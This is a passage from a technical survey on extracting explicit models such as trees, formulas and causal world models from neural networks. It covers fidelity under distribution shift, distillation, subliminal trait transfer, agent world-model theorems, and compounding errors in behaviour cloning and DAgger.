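The selector has to make this inequality hold. The algorithm searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the accepted inputs is much larger under Q than under P. When it finds one, it rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is very large, which removes far more of Q than of P. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. It applies the same procedure to the inputs that g rejects. The final R is about 1/η.

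The guarantee also extends to formulas that fit only approximately. The bound then depends on the formula with the smallest combined error under P and Q. The error on accepted inputs from Q is at most that formula's error under Q, plus 1/η times the sum of its error under P and the smallest error any formula achieves under P, plus ε. For example, if a formula is wrong on 0.1% of uniform forms and on no deployment forms, and the selector may reject 5% of uniform forms (η = 0.05), the error on accepted deployment forms is at most 4% plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

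The same technique covers constant-depth circuits, which, according to Klivans and colleagues, previously had an efficient TDS learner but no efficient PQ learner. They leave open whether the two models are still equivalent when the training distribution is fixed, for example to the uniform distribution.

These results have two drawbacks for extraction. First, the classifier g comes from fitting a polynomial, so even if the network computes a short list of conditions, the output is a thresholded polynomial rather than that list. Second, the selector has to accept most uniformly random forms, but real forms may look nothing like them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then close to 1, and the selector can reject every real form without violating the guarantee.

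## How well do extracted models hold up under shift in experiments?

In experiments, a model made to imitate a network usually agrees with it less once the inputs change, and often the match was not close even before the change. Most of this evidence comes from transformers with one part simplified and from networks trained to copy other networks, so it is only indirect evidence about trees and formulas. Boix-Adserà's recovery of random decision trees involved no shift, because the training and test inputs were both uniformly random. Some studies measure fidelity and others correctness, and under a shift one can rise while the other falls.

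### Simplified transformers on new structures

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They were always right on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training with other bracket types, almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

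The second layer does the matching through attention. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and it takes information from earlier positions according to how well their keys match its query. In these models both vectors have 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected them for 1,000 training strings and built a simplified model that keeps only the few directions along which the vectors varied most. In another version, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's centre. Interpretability researchers often use both methods to make attention readable.

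With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still solved almost all the strings, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably, so both its fidelity and its correctness fell. Length does not explain the gap, because it also appeared on new patterns of up to 32 symbols, and the familiar patterns had up to 30.

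The simplification seems to lose fine distinctions of depth. The strongest directions show whether a bracket sits at an odd or an even depth, and when the simplified model attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was typically an even number of positions away from the right one. An eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. As with x42 and x88 on the application forms, nothing in the extraction inputs showed that the lost feature would matter later. Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting the simplification on shifted inputs might narrow the gap, but a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still drop out.

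They found a similar gap on a more natural task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained four-layer transformers on about 202,000 Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The main comparison covers only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement is an error by the simplified model. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not fall noticeably on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because brackets in code written by people are correlated with other cues.

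Agreement fell most on closing brackets and on names that had appeared earlier in the function. It fell less on whitespace and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. In the worst case, cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% agreement on repeated names in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Overall, the simplified models agreed with the original less often on characters it got wrong. Craven and Shavlik's trees had the same weakness on DNA promoters.

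The gap does not always appear. Friedman and colleagues used SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model must translate into commands, to test combinations with a verb that appears only on its own in the original training data. They added more verbs to the training data, which helps transformers with this test. The original model then reached about 99%, and the simplified versions showed no visible loss of fidelity. On commands longer than any in training, the original model reached only about 60%, and the simplified versions showed a small but consistent loss of fidelity.

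The experiments used small models, and each simplified a single layer or head. Simplifying a whole circuit at once could cause larger deviations. The simplified transformers also remain partly opaque, but any method that fits a simple description to activations from one distribution would be vulnerable to the same kind of failure.

### When the simpler model does better

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that uses no data. They replaced ordinary attention, which spreads over several positions, with attention to the single best match. This version behaved like the original on all the bracket tests except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The improvement was largest at the greatest depths and in cases where the original attended mainly to the right bracket but also to others. Using the simplified model to predict the original's accuracy on deep nesting would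 therefore have given too high an estimate.

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues reported that a formula they had extracted from a neural network generalised better than the network did. A formula that is more accurate than its network on shifted inputs must disagree with it on some of them, so the gain in accuracy came with a loss of fidelity to the network.

A simpler model can do better when the true rule is simple in the same way. Matching a bracket requires attention to exactly one earlier position, so removing the rest of the attention removes only noise. Dropping dimensions according to how much they vary on the training strings has no such connection to the task, and it made generalisation worse. An owner can therefore expect an improvement only if there is some reason, other than the explicit model's small size, to think that its class fits the problem.

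### Copies with enough capacity that still differ

Distilling one network (the teacher) into another (the student) gives a cleaner test of fidelity. If the two have the same architecture, the student could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training seldom produces a perfect match. Their students learned only from the teacher's output probabilities, not from true labels, and the main measure of fidelity was how often student and teacher gave the same top answer on held-out images.

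Extraction worked in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. A student with the same architecture, trained on the 60,000 images of the full training set and several hundred thousand more from a related dataset, agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

The result was very different for a ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Adding synthetic images to the distillation data raised how often student and teacher agreed, but agreement stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its teacher when it had little distillation data, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any single student, higher agreement came with slightly higher accuracy.

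Even these agreement figures overstate how much the student has learned about its particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a second, independently trained teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Two accurate models agree on many images because both are right, so reports of an explicit model's fidelity need a similar control, such as a tree extracted from another network trained on the same task.

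Stanton and colleagues then tested whether the student disagreed with its teachers because it had not seen enough of the right inputs. They tried many ways of altering the images for a group of five teachers, and the best reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for a baseline with ordinary flips and crops. Training on random noise or on images of a different type lowered both accuracy and agreement below the baseline. They also trained teachers on only half of the training images. Students distilled on the other half agreed more with the teachers, but students distilled on the teachers' own half were more accurate. The best agreement was again about 85%.

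The main cause was that students did not match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. When those images were heavily altered, agreement on them fell to about 60% for a student with the same architecture as its teacher. In a simpler experiment with a ResNet-20, agreement was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Varied data would in principle constrain the student more, but they also make the training problem harder to solve.

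A student that started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random weights ended in a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25%, but reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher when it was 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from an unrelated random start.

This is a failure of gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, so it need not affect explicit models. For example, the second phase of Boix-Adserà's algorithm finds the best tree among its candidates by exact search. If that tree disagrees with the network on the sample, none of the candidates matches the network better. When a neural student disagrees with the network, by contrast, there may be no good match, or training may have failed to find one.

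Later studies confirm the gap but disagree about how much it matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students with the same architecture as their teachers. Fidelity never reached 100%, but it correlated strongly with the gain from distillation, especially on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made language models more similar to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this similarity correlated only weakly with performance, and not to a statistically significant degree. Some of the disagreement may come from the different measures. The first study counts identical top answers, while the second compares the wording and meaning of whole responses, which can look quite different even when both are correct.

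Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, suggest another reason why accuracy can improve without the student closely matching its teacher. In their models, distillation speeds up training but does not improve the final model. They prove this speedup, under certain conditions, for generalised linear models, which apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and for rank-1 matrix approximation. If the same holds for large networks, a student's improved accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned the teacher's rule.

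### Copying a network's representations

None of the CIFAR-100 agreement figures involve a distribution shift at test time. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student keeps its teacher's robustness to such a shift. Their teachers were pretrained image networks such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and is unusually robust to shifts. Each student had its teacher's architecture and started from random weights. It learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each image, the list of numbers that later layers would use to classify the image.

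The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on new images. The study covered six pretrained models and eight datasets with distribution shifts, five of them variations on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Robustness here means how much a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds that expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on unshifted images.

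The students did about as well as their teachers on unshifted images but much worse on shifted ones. On the ImageNet variations, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and their teachers, and they did worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, and on DomainNet, which mixes image styles. These figures measure correctness, but they also imply a loss of fidelity, because a student that reproduced its teacher's representations on the shifted images would have supported an equally good classifier.

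Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to networks also picking up features that have no correlation with the label. The usual explanation is that a network relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that happens to accompany the right label in the training data. They argue that this does not fit because the students copied their teachers' representations, so any such correlations should have affected teacher and student alike.

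Suppose an image has a core feature, worth +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and a background feature that averages 0.5 for both. A hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. During training, images of the unit's own class increase its weight on the background, and images of the other class decrease it. These changes cancel while the unit is equally active on both classes. But training makes the unit active mostly on its own class, so the decreases mostly stop and its weight on the background grows.

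Once the weights on both features are 1, the unit outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for its own class and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for the other, so the background does no harm yet. If the background value then shifts to −0.5, the unit outputs 0 for both classes and can no longer tell them apart. A linear unit would avoid this because it responds to both classes, so their updates to the background weight cancel throughout training.

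Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks with many core and background features. The error on the training distribution approaches zero, but the error after the background shifts stays large. They also prove that the units pick up almost no background in networks without the nonlinear step. The proof assumes an idealised data model and a classification task. Their simulations show the same effect when the task is to copy representations. However, the evidence that this effect explains the loss in large image networks is mostly measurements of unit activity and maps of which parts of an image affect the prediction.

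A small tree or short formula can use only a few features, so it would probably be less prone to this problem. But extraction could still select a background feature as a proxy for a core one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, the student matched its teacher less well away from the distillation data. In "subliminal learning", a term Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a student moves towards its teacher even on inputs that have nothing to do with those data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The teacher is a language model instructed to love cats. It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything else. Another copy of the model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In some cases, this student then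 names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to find the effect when teacher and student started from different weights, and they gave a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at θ₀ that takes one gradient step towards those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The component of this direction along Δ has the same sign as

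Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed to first order. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are. If Δ was itself a small gradient step that taught the teacher a trait, the student's step also teaches it the trait, or at least does not work against it.

If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, its derivatives and initial outputs differ from the teacher's, and nothing guarantees the sign, though the theorem does not rule out transfer. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem also covers only the first step. Over many steps, the student's derivatives change, and a teacher that has moved far from θ₀ may no longer move the student in a useful direction. In their experiments with small networks, transfer first rose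 as the teacher moved further from the start and then fell.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the one-step argument holds in ordinary multi-step training. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match those three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% by chance.

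The student's gradient was only weakly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the gradient's component in that direction at every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, while the match on the three extra outputs barely changed. Two students can therefore copy the teacher about equally well on the distillation data and behave very differently elsewhere.

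Transfer depends heavily on which outputs the student sees. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the one-step effect in terms of the last hidden layer and finds that it weakens when there are far fewer extra outputs than units in that layer. Zhang and Chen tested outputs that a real task would use. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing images while still classifying digits normally, then had the student copy only the teacher's answers on digits. A narrow classical network passed on about 40% of the confusion, wider ones less, and convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, almost none. A simulated quantum network passed on 95%.

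### Whether a shared start is necessary

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights, because the same number patterns correspond to the same preferences only in models that do. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number lists, and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

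The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives those students' median increase over the matching control, in percentage points.

| Model family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
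| Pythia | Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training text, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more such students than chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared start. A shared start does make the effect much stronger in Pythia, where the median increase is about 44 times larger for identical models than for models that share neither weights nor data order. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights made no clear difference. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models appeared only after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

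Number frequencies alone may explain part of the transfer. Tang and colleagues generated new lists by drawing each number independently at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's answers. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger, instruction-trained models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers nearly destroyed the effect, so different features of the lists seem to carry the signal in different models.

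Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for every next word, using texts that mentioned no animals. The teacher's animal preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the probabilities can reveal the preference, since a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where it does not appear in the text. Removing animal names from the comparison of probabilities greatly reduced transfer, although some remained in pairs of identical models.

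Researchers also disagree about which training conditions transfer requires. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small added matrix whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer with full training in three larger models, and none with plain gradient descent in place of an adaptive method, which scales each weight's step separately. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full training and plain gradient descent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using a much higher learning rate. Their result shows that transfer can occur without LoRA or an adaptive method, but not that it is common when large models are fully trained.

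The trait can be fragile under shift. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default opening instruction in place. At the best rank, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the same instruction was present, but in only 12.9% when the instruction was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. The animal-preference results measure only fidelity to the teacher, since there is no correct favourite animal. In the digit experiment the trait is accuracy, so the same result measures both fidelity and accuracy.

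An extracted tree or automaton shares no weights with the network, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to match the network beyond the inputs used in extraction. This protects it from hidden traits that depend on a shared initialization, but its agreement with the network on new inputs has to come from the extracted rule itself. It can still inherit traits that are visible in the network's outputs. For example, a simple model fitted to the number lists from Pythia would reproduce their frequencies, and a student trained on numbers from that model could still pick up the teacher's favourite animal.

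## What can be extracted from a network that acts?

A network that steers a robot or plays a game affects its own later inputs, unlike one that classifies forms, because each action changes the situation it faces next. Such a network computes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A policy that does well under enough changes to its environment, or on long enough goals, must encode a model of that environment, and its choices alone are enough to recover the model. But this guarantee covers only situations in which the policy is already competent. An explicit copy of the policy can also make mistakes that lead it to situations that never came up during extraction, and the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps.

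### A causal model from choices under shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, this model determines what happens when someone sets a variable to a particular value.

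The agent makes a decision to earn a payoff, and its regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible one. The theorem assumes that the agent responds to a known shift and its regret is at most δ under every shift in a large family. The family includes changes such as forcing a variable to a value, and all random mixtures of them.

Suppose an agent approves or rejects loans. It gets a reward of 1 for approving someone who repays or rejecting someone who doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden variables describe each applicant: whether they have a job and whether they repay. The agent sees nothing about the individual applicant.

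Suppose one shift gives every applicant a job, and under another nobody repays. If most people given jobs repay, an optimal agent approves everyone under the first shift and rejects everyone under the second. When a share q of applicants comes from the first shift and the rest from the second, the agent should approve exactly when more than half of all applicants repay. If it switches from rejecting to approving at q = 0.714, the repayment rate among people given jobs must be 0.5/0.714, or about 70%.

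If the agent rejects after a shift takes everyone's job away, the extractor mixes in applicants who are certain to repay. If the agent switches to approving when these make up 37.5% of the total, then 20% of people without jobs repay. This differs from the 70% rate among people with jobs, so having a job affects repayment. The theory rules out causal loops, so repayment cannot also affect having a job. The extractor then leaves jobs unshifted and mixes in certain non-payers. The agent might switch when the original applicants make up 83.3% of the total (q = 0.833), which gives an overall repayment rate of 60% and means that 80% of applicants have jobs. The three switching points determine the whole model, even though the agent only outputs approve or reject.

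With more variables, the proof works backwards from the payoff to its direct causes, then to their causes, and so on. A short post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, similarly gives the intuition that an agent that controls its payoff despite disturbances must account for the payoff's causes, and therefore for their causes too.

An imperfect agent may not switch exactly where an optimal one would. With a regret of up to 0.05, the loan agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75 in the first mixture, so the recovered rate could be anywhere from 67% to 74%. In general, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute a low-regret policy for each shift.

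The theorem excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average. It assumes that the extractor knows the payoff function, that the variables include all common causes, and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove the last assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which covers agents whose actions change their environment.

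The extraction is still inefficient. To find one variable's probabilities, the proof varies the settings of the others, and 19 yes/no variables have about 524,000 joint settings. Richens and Everitt leave efficient algorithms to future work.

The larger limitation is that extracting a model that holds under shift requires an agent that is already competent under shift. Suppose the loan agent has seen only ordinary applicants and acts as if 60% repay, whatever happens to their jobs. It switches at q = 0.833 under every job shift, so the extracted model shows no effect of jobs on repayment. That model fairly describes the agent's behavior but is false about the world. The procedure can't detect this error, so the owner has to establish the agent's competence under each shift separately, using data from the shifted environments.

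### A world model from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the range of shifts with a range of goals. The environment has finitely many states, and every state must be reachable from every other. After each action it moves to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can always see the current state. The explicit model to extract is the table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance p that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

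A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and picks actions. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

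To find p for one transition, the algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require it to return to state s and take action a, N times in all. One goal requires the transition to s′ to happen at most k times, and the other requires it to happen more than k times. The agent must choose at the start, by taking action a for one goal or a different action b for the other. The algorithm raises k from zero and records the k at which the agent changes its choice.

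Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part with probability 0.3 and the goal allows ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse goal as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. It can therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

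N attempts need a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, and the theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 the bound gives:

| Attempts | Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode an accurate model, if it maintains that rate on very long goals. When δ is small, the true error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. The bound is less informative for rare events. For p = 0.001 and 100 attempts by an optimal agent, it is 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent's choices may be the same as if the event were impossible.

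The algorithm reads only the agent's first action, so nobody has to carry out the attempts. But the goals are unwieldy, because the choice for 50 attempts, written out in full, covers 2^50 (about 10^15) sequences of successes and failures. Richens and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, with weaker guarantees, that compares streaks. For the gripper, it would offer the agent a choice between ten failures in a row, which has a 2.8% chance, and k successes in a row, which has a chance of 30% for k = 1, 9% for k = 2 and 2.7% for k = 3. The agent switches to the failures at k = 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.275 for the success rate of 0.3.

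Richens and colleagues prove that an agent need not contain such a model if it is optimal for every goal about the next state but carries no guarantee for longer goals. Such a short-sighted agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. Its choices are all consistent with an environment in which every action has the same effect, whatever the transition probabilities are. Longer goals make it possible to extract a model because they require the agent to compare an action's successes with the same action's failures.

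The test of the simpler algorithm used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents, because each failed completely on some goals, but recovery worked well on average.

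Raising the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error for the best agents only from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error is probably in what the agents themselves learned, because ten thousand steps give about 100 visits to each state-action pair, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03. The agents were also designed to learn an explicit table of transition probabilities and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour when there is one, but it does not test the more surprising claim that agents trained without a model also contain one.

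What the algorithm recovers depends on how one measures competence. If the agent succeeds in the real environment, the recovered table is approximately correct about that environment. If the agent only acts consistently with its own beliefs, the algorithm recovers those beliefs with the same error bound, whether or not they are true.

The table also gives less information about distribution shift than a causal model does. If two variables always change together from one step to the next, the transition probabilities generally do not show which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore be optimal for every goal without the causal knowledge it would need if someone altered the mechanism that determines one of the variables.

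### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Both theorems assume the extractor can put the agent in any situation. Often people can only observe the agent in one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible. It assumes that the agent maximises a known payoff according to some internal causal model, and that this model is right about the effect of every decision in the training environment. The observer can rule out a decision in the new environment only if it would be inferior under every internal model that fits the observations.

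In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, and 40% of patients have controlled blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A for half of them. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that controls blood pressure. The training data contain no information on how either treatment works for the other 60% of patients once their blood pressure is controlled. B could now succeed in 40% to 100% of patients, and A in 20% to 80%. An agent that believes A is better after this change and one that believes B is better would have behaved identically in training.

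The observer can rule out A exactly when B's successes among patients whose blood pressure was already under control, as a share of all patients, exceed A's by more than the share of patients for whom there are no such data. In the example, the observer cannot rule out A, because 40% is not more than 20% plus 60%. If 90% of patients had started with their blood pressure under control, and successes within that group had made up 80% of all patients for B and 60% for A, the observer could predict that the agent will not choose A, because 80% is more than 60% plus 10%.

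If the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training behaviour they have seen. A sample of the new patients helps, but not always enough. In another version of the example, the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, and the observer still can't exclude either treatment. The bounds also widen if the agent pursues something only correlated with the payoff.

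Unlike this observer, an owner with query access can describe the second drug to the agent and see which treatment it picks, provided the agent accepts such descriptions as input. This settles the cases that somebody thinks to describe.

### When the agent has a model of its own

Some agents contain a component built to be a world model. It encodes the agent's observations as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change after each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that this component can be badly wrong in an agent that performs well, which makes it a less reliable starting point for extraction than it seems.

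They call a latent model faithful if it meets two conditions. The next latent state it predicts must match the encoding of the environment's actual next state, and different states of the environment must have different encodings. To test the first condition, they had the model predict many steps ahead from one starting point and measured how much of the variation in the actual encodings its predictions explained. A faithful model's predictions would explain 100% of the variation for any number of steps.

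Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated tasks, including swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. On that task, a version of the agent TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, although its predictions 30 steps ahead scored only 5%. A version of another agent, LeWM, scored 94% on prediction but earned only 195. Both received a single camera image and the true velocities. LeWM plans by searching through its model's predictions, so good predictions over 30 steps were apparently not enough for a task that takes longer. TD-MPC2 trains directly on reward, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may compensate for the poor model.

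This is consistent with the theorem about general agents, because the theorem covers agents that can pursue many long goals and these agents were trained for one task. But an owner who reads the rule off the component labelled "world model" may extract something that hardly affects the agent's behaviour. The tasks were deliberately easy and deterministic, so they serve as counterexamples but do not show how common the problem is.

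### Why a copy's errors can compound

Now suppose that the owner wants the policy as an explicit model, say a decision tree that steers a robot along a corridor. The obvious method, called behaviour cloning, is to run the network, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a tree to these pairs. The network keeps the robot near the middle of the corridor, so nearly all the recorded states are there. One wrong action by the tree can take the robot towards a wall, where the tree had little or no training data and may go on making mistakes. The extraction distribution consists of states the network visits, but the tree's own actions determine the deployment distribution, so the tree causes the shift.

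Let a run last H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and suppose that on the states the network visits at any given step, the tree disagrees with it with probability at most ε. Before step t the tree has had t − 1 chances to depart from the network's path, so it has done so with probability at most (t − 1)ε. The distributions of states at step t therefore differ by at most (t − 1)ε in total variation, and the chance of a disagreement at step t is at most tε. The same reasoning bounds the extra cost at that step. Adding up all the steps gives

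extra cost ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2.

The square of the horizon appears because there are H chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to H steps. The worst case is a corridor in which the tree never recovers. With ε = 0.1%, the expected numbers of bad steps are:

| Steps in a run | If the tree recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
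| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

A tree with 99.9% fidelity on the network's states can thus spend more than a third of a long run in trouble.

The bound starts from an error rate per step, but an error rate per run can be a better starting point. If the explicit class contains the network's policy exactly, one can treat each run as a single example and keep only trees that match the network on every step of every recorded run. The usual bound for finite classes then applies to runs. For three-question trees, 4,240 recorded runs are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the tree departs from the network in at most 1% of runs, however long the runs are. The extra cost is then at most 1% of the largest possible cost of a run. The quadratic growth is mainly a danger for copies that cannot match the network exactly, and readable copies usually cannot.

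### Asking the network about the copy's own states

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published an algorithm that addresses the problem directly. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", works as follows when the source is a network:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
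4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, fit a new copy, and repeat from step 2.

In the corridor, the second round includes states near the wall, each labelled with the action that leads back to the middle. The algorithm keeps the old data because a copy fitted only to the latest states could choose the wrong actions in the middle.

The benefit is that ε now measures disagreement on the copy's own states. To see what this does to the cost, imagine that the copy controls the first t steps of a run and the network controls the rest. Letting the copy control one more step changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with probability at most ε. If one wrong action followed by the network's control costs at most u extra, the total over all H steps is at most

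uεH.

If ε = 0.1%, H = 1,000 and the network needs five steps to bring the robot back, the result is 5 bad steps, compared with 368. DAgger helps when the network can recover, but if a single mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as H and the quadratic bound returns.

Step 3 only requires running the network. But step 2 requires a simulator or a setting where the copy's early mistakes do no harm, and the network's answers may be poor in states it would rarely reach by itself. A small tree may also fit this wider range of states less well than it fitted the network's own path, so ε can rise.

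VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, applied this approach to decision trees. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, measured by the gap between the network's value estimates for the best and worst actions. The tree therefore uses more of its limited number of leaves on those states. The resulting trees were simple enough for the researchers to prove properties of them, for example that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong.

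### Stopping before the copy goes wrong

DAgger assumes the copy will act in the environment where it learned. If the corridor floor becomes slippery, the same actions lead to different states. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this case and allows the copy to stop partway through a run. It extends PQ learning, in which a classifier may reject inputs, to sequences of actions.

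The learner receives recorded runs of the expert (here the network) in the training environment, with states and actions. From the test environment it receives runs with the states only, as when someone has dashcam footage but no record of the steering. The two environments share states, actions and costs but may differ arbitrarily in how actions change the state. The learner returns a policy and a stopping rule that must satisfy two conditions:

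- In the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a share ε of runs.
- In the test environment, its expected cost up to the moment it stops exceeds the expert's cost, under the same stopping rule, by at most ε.

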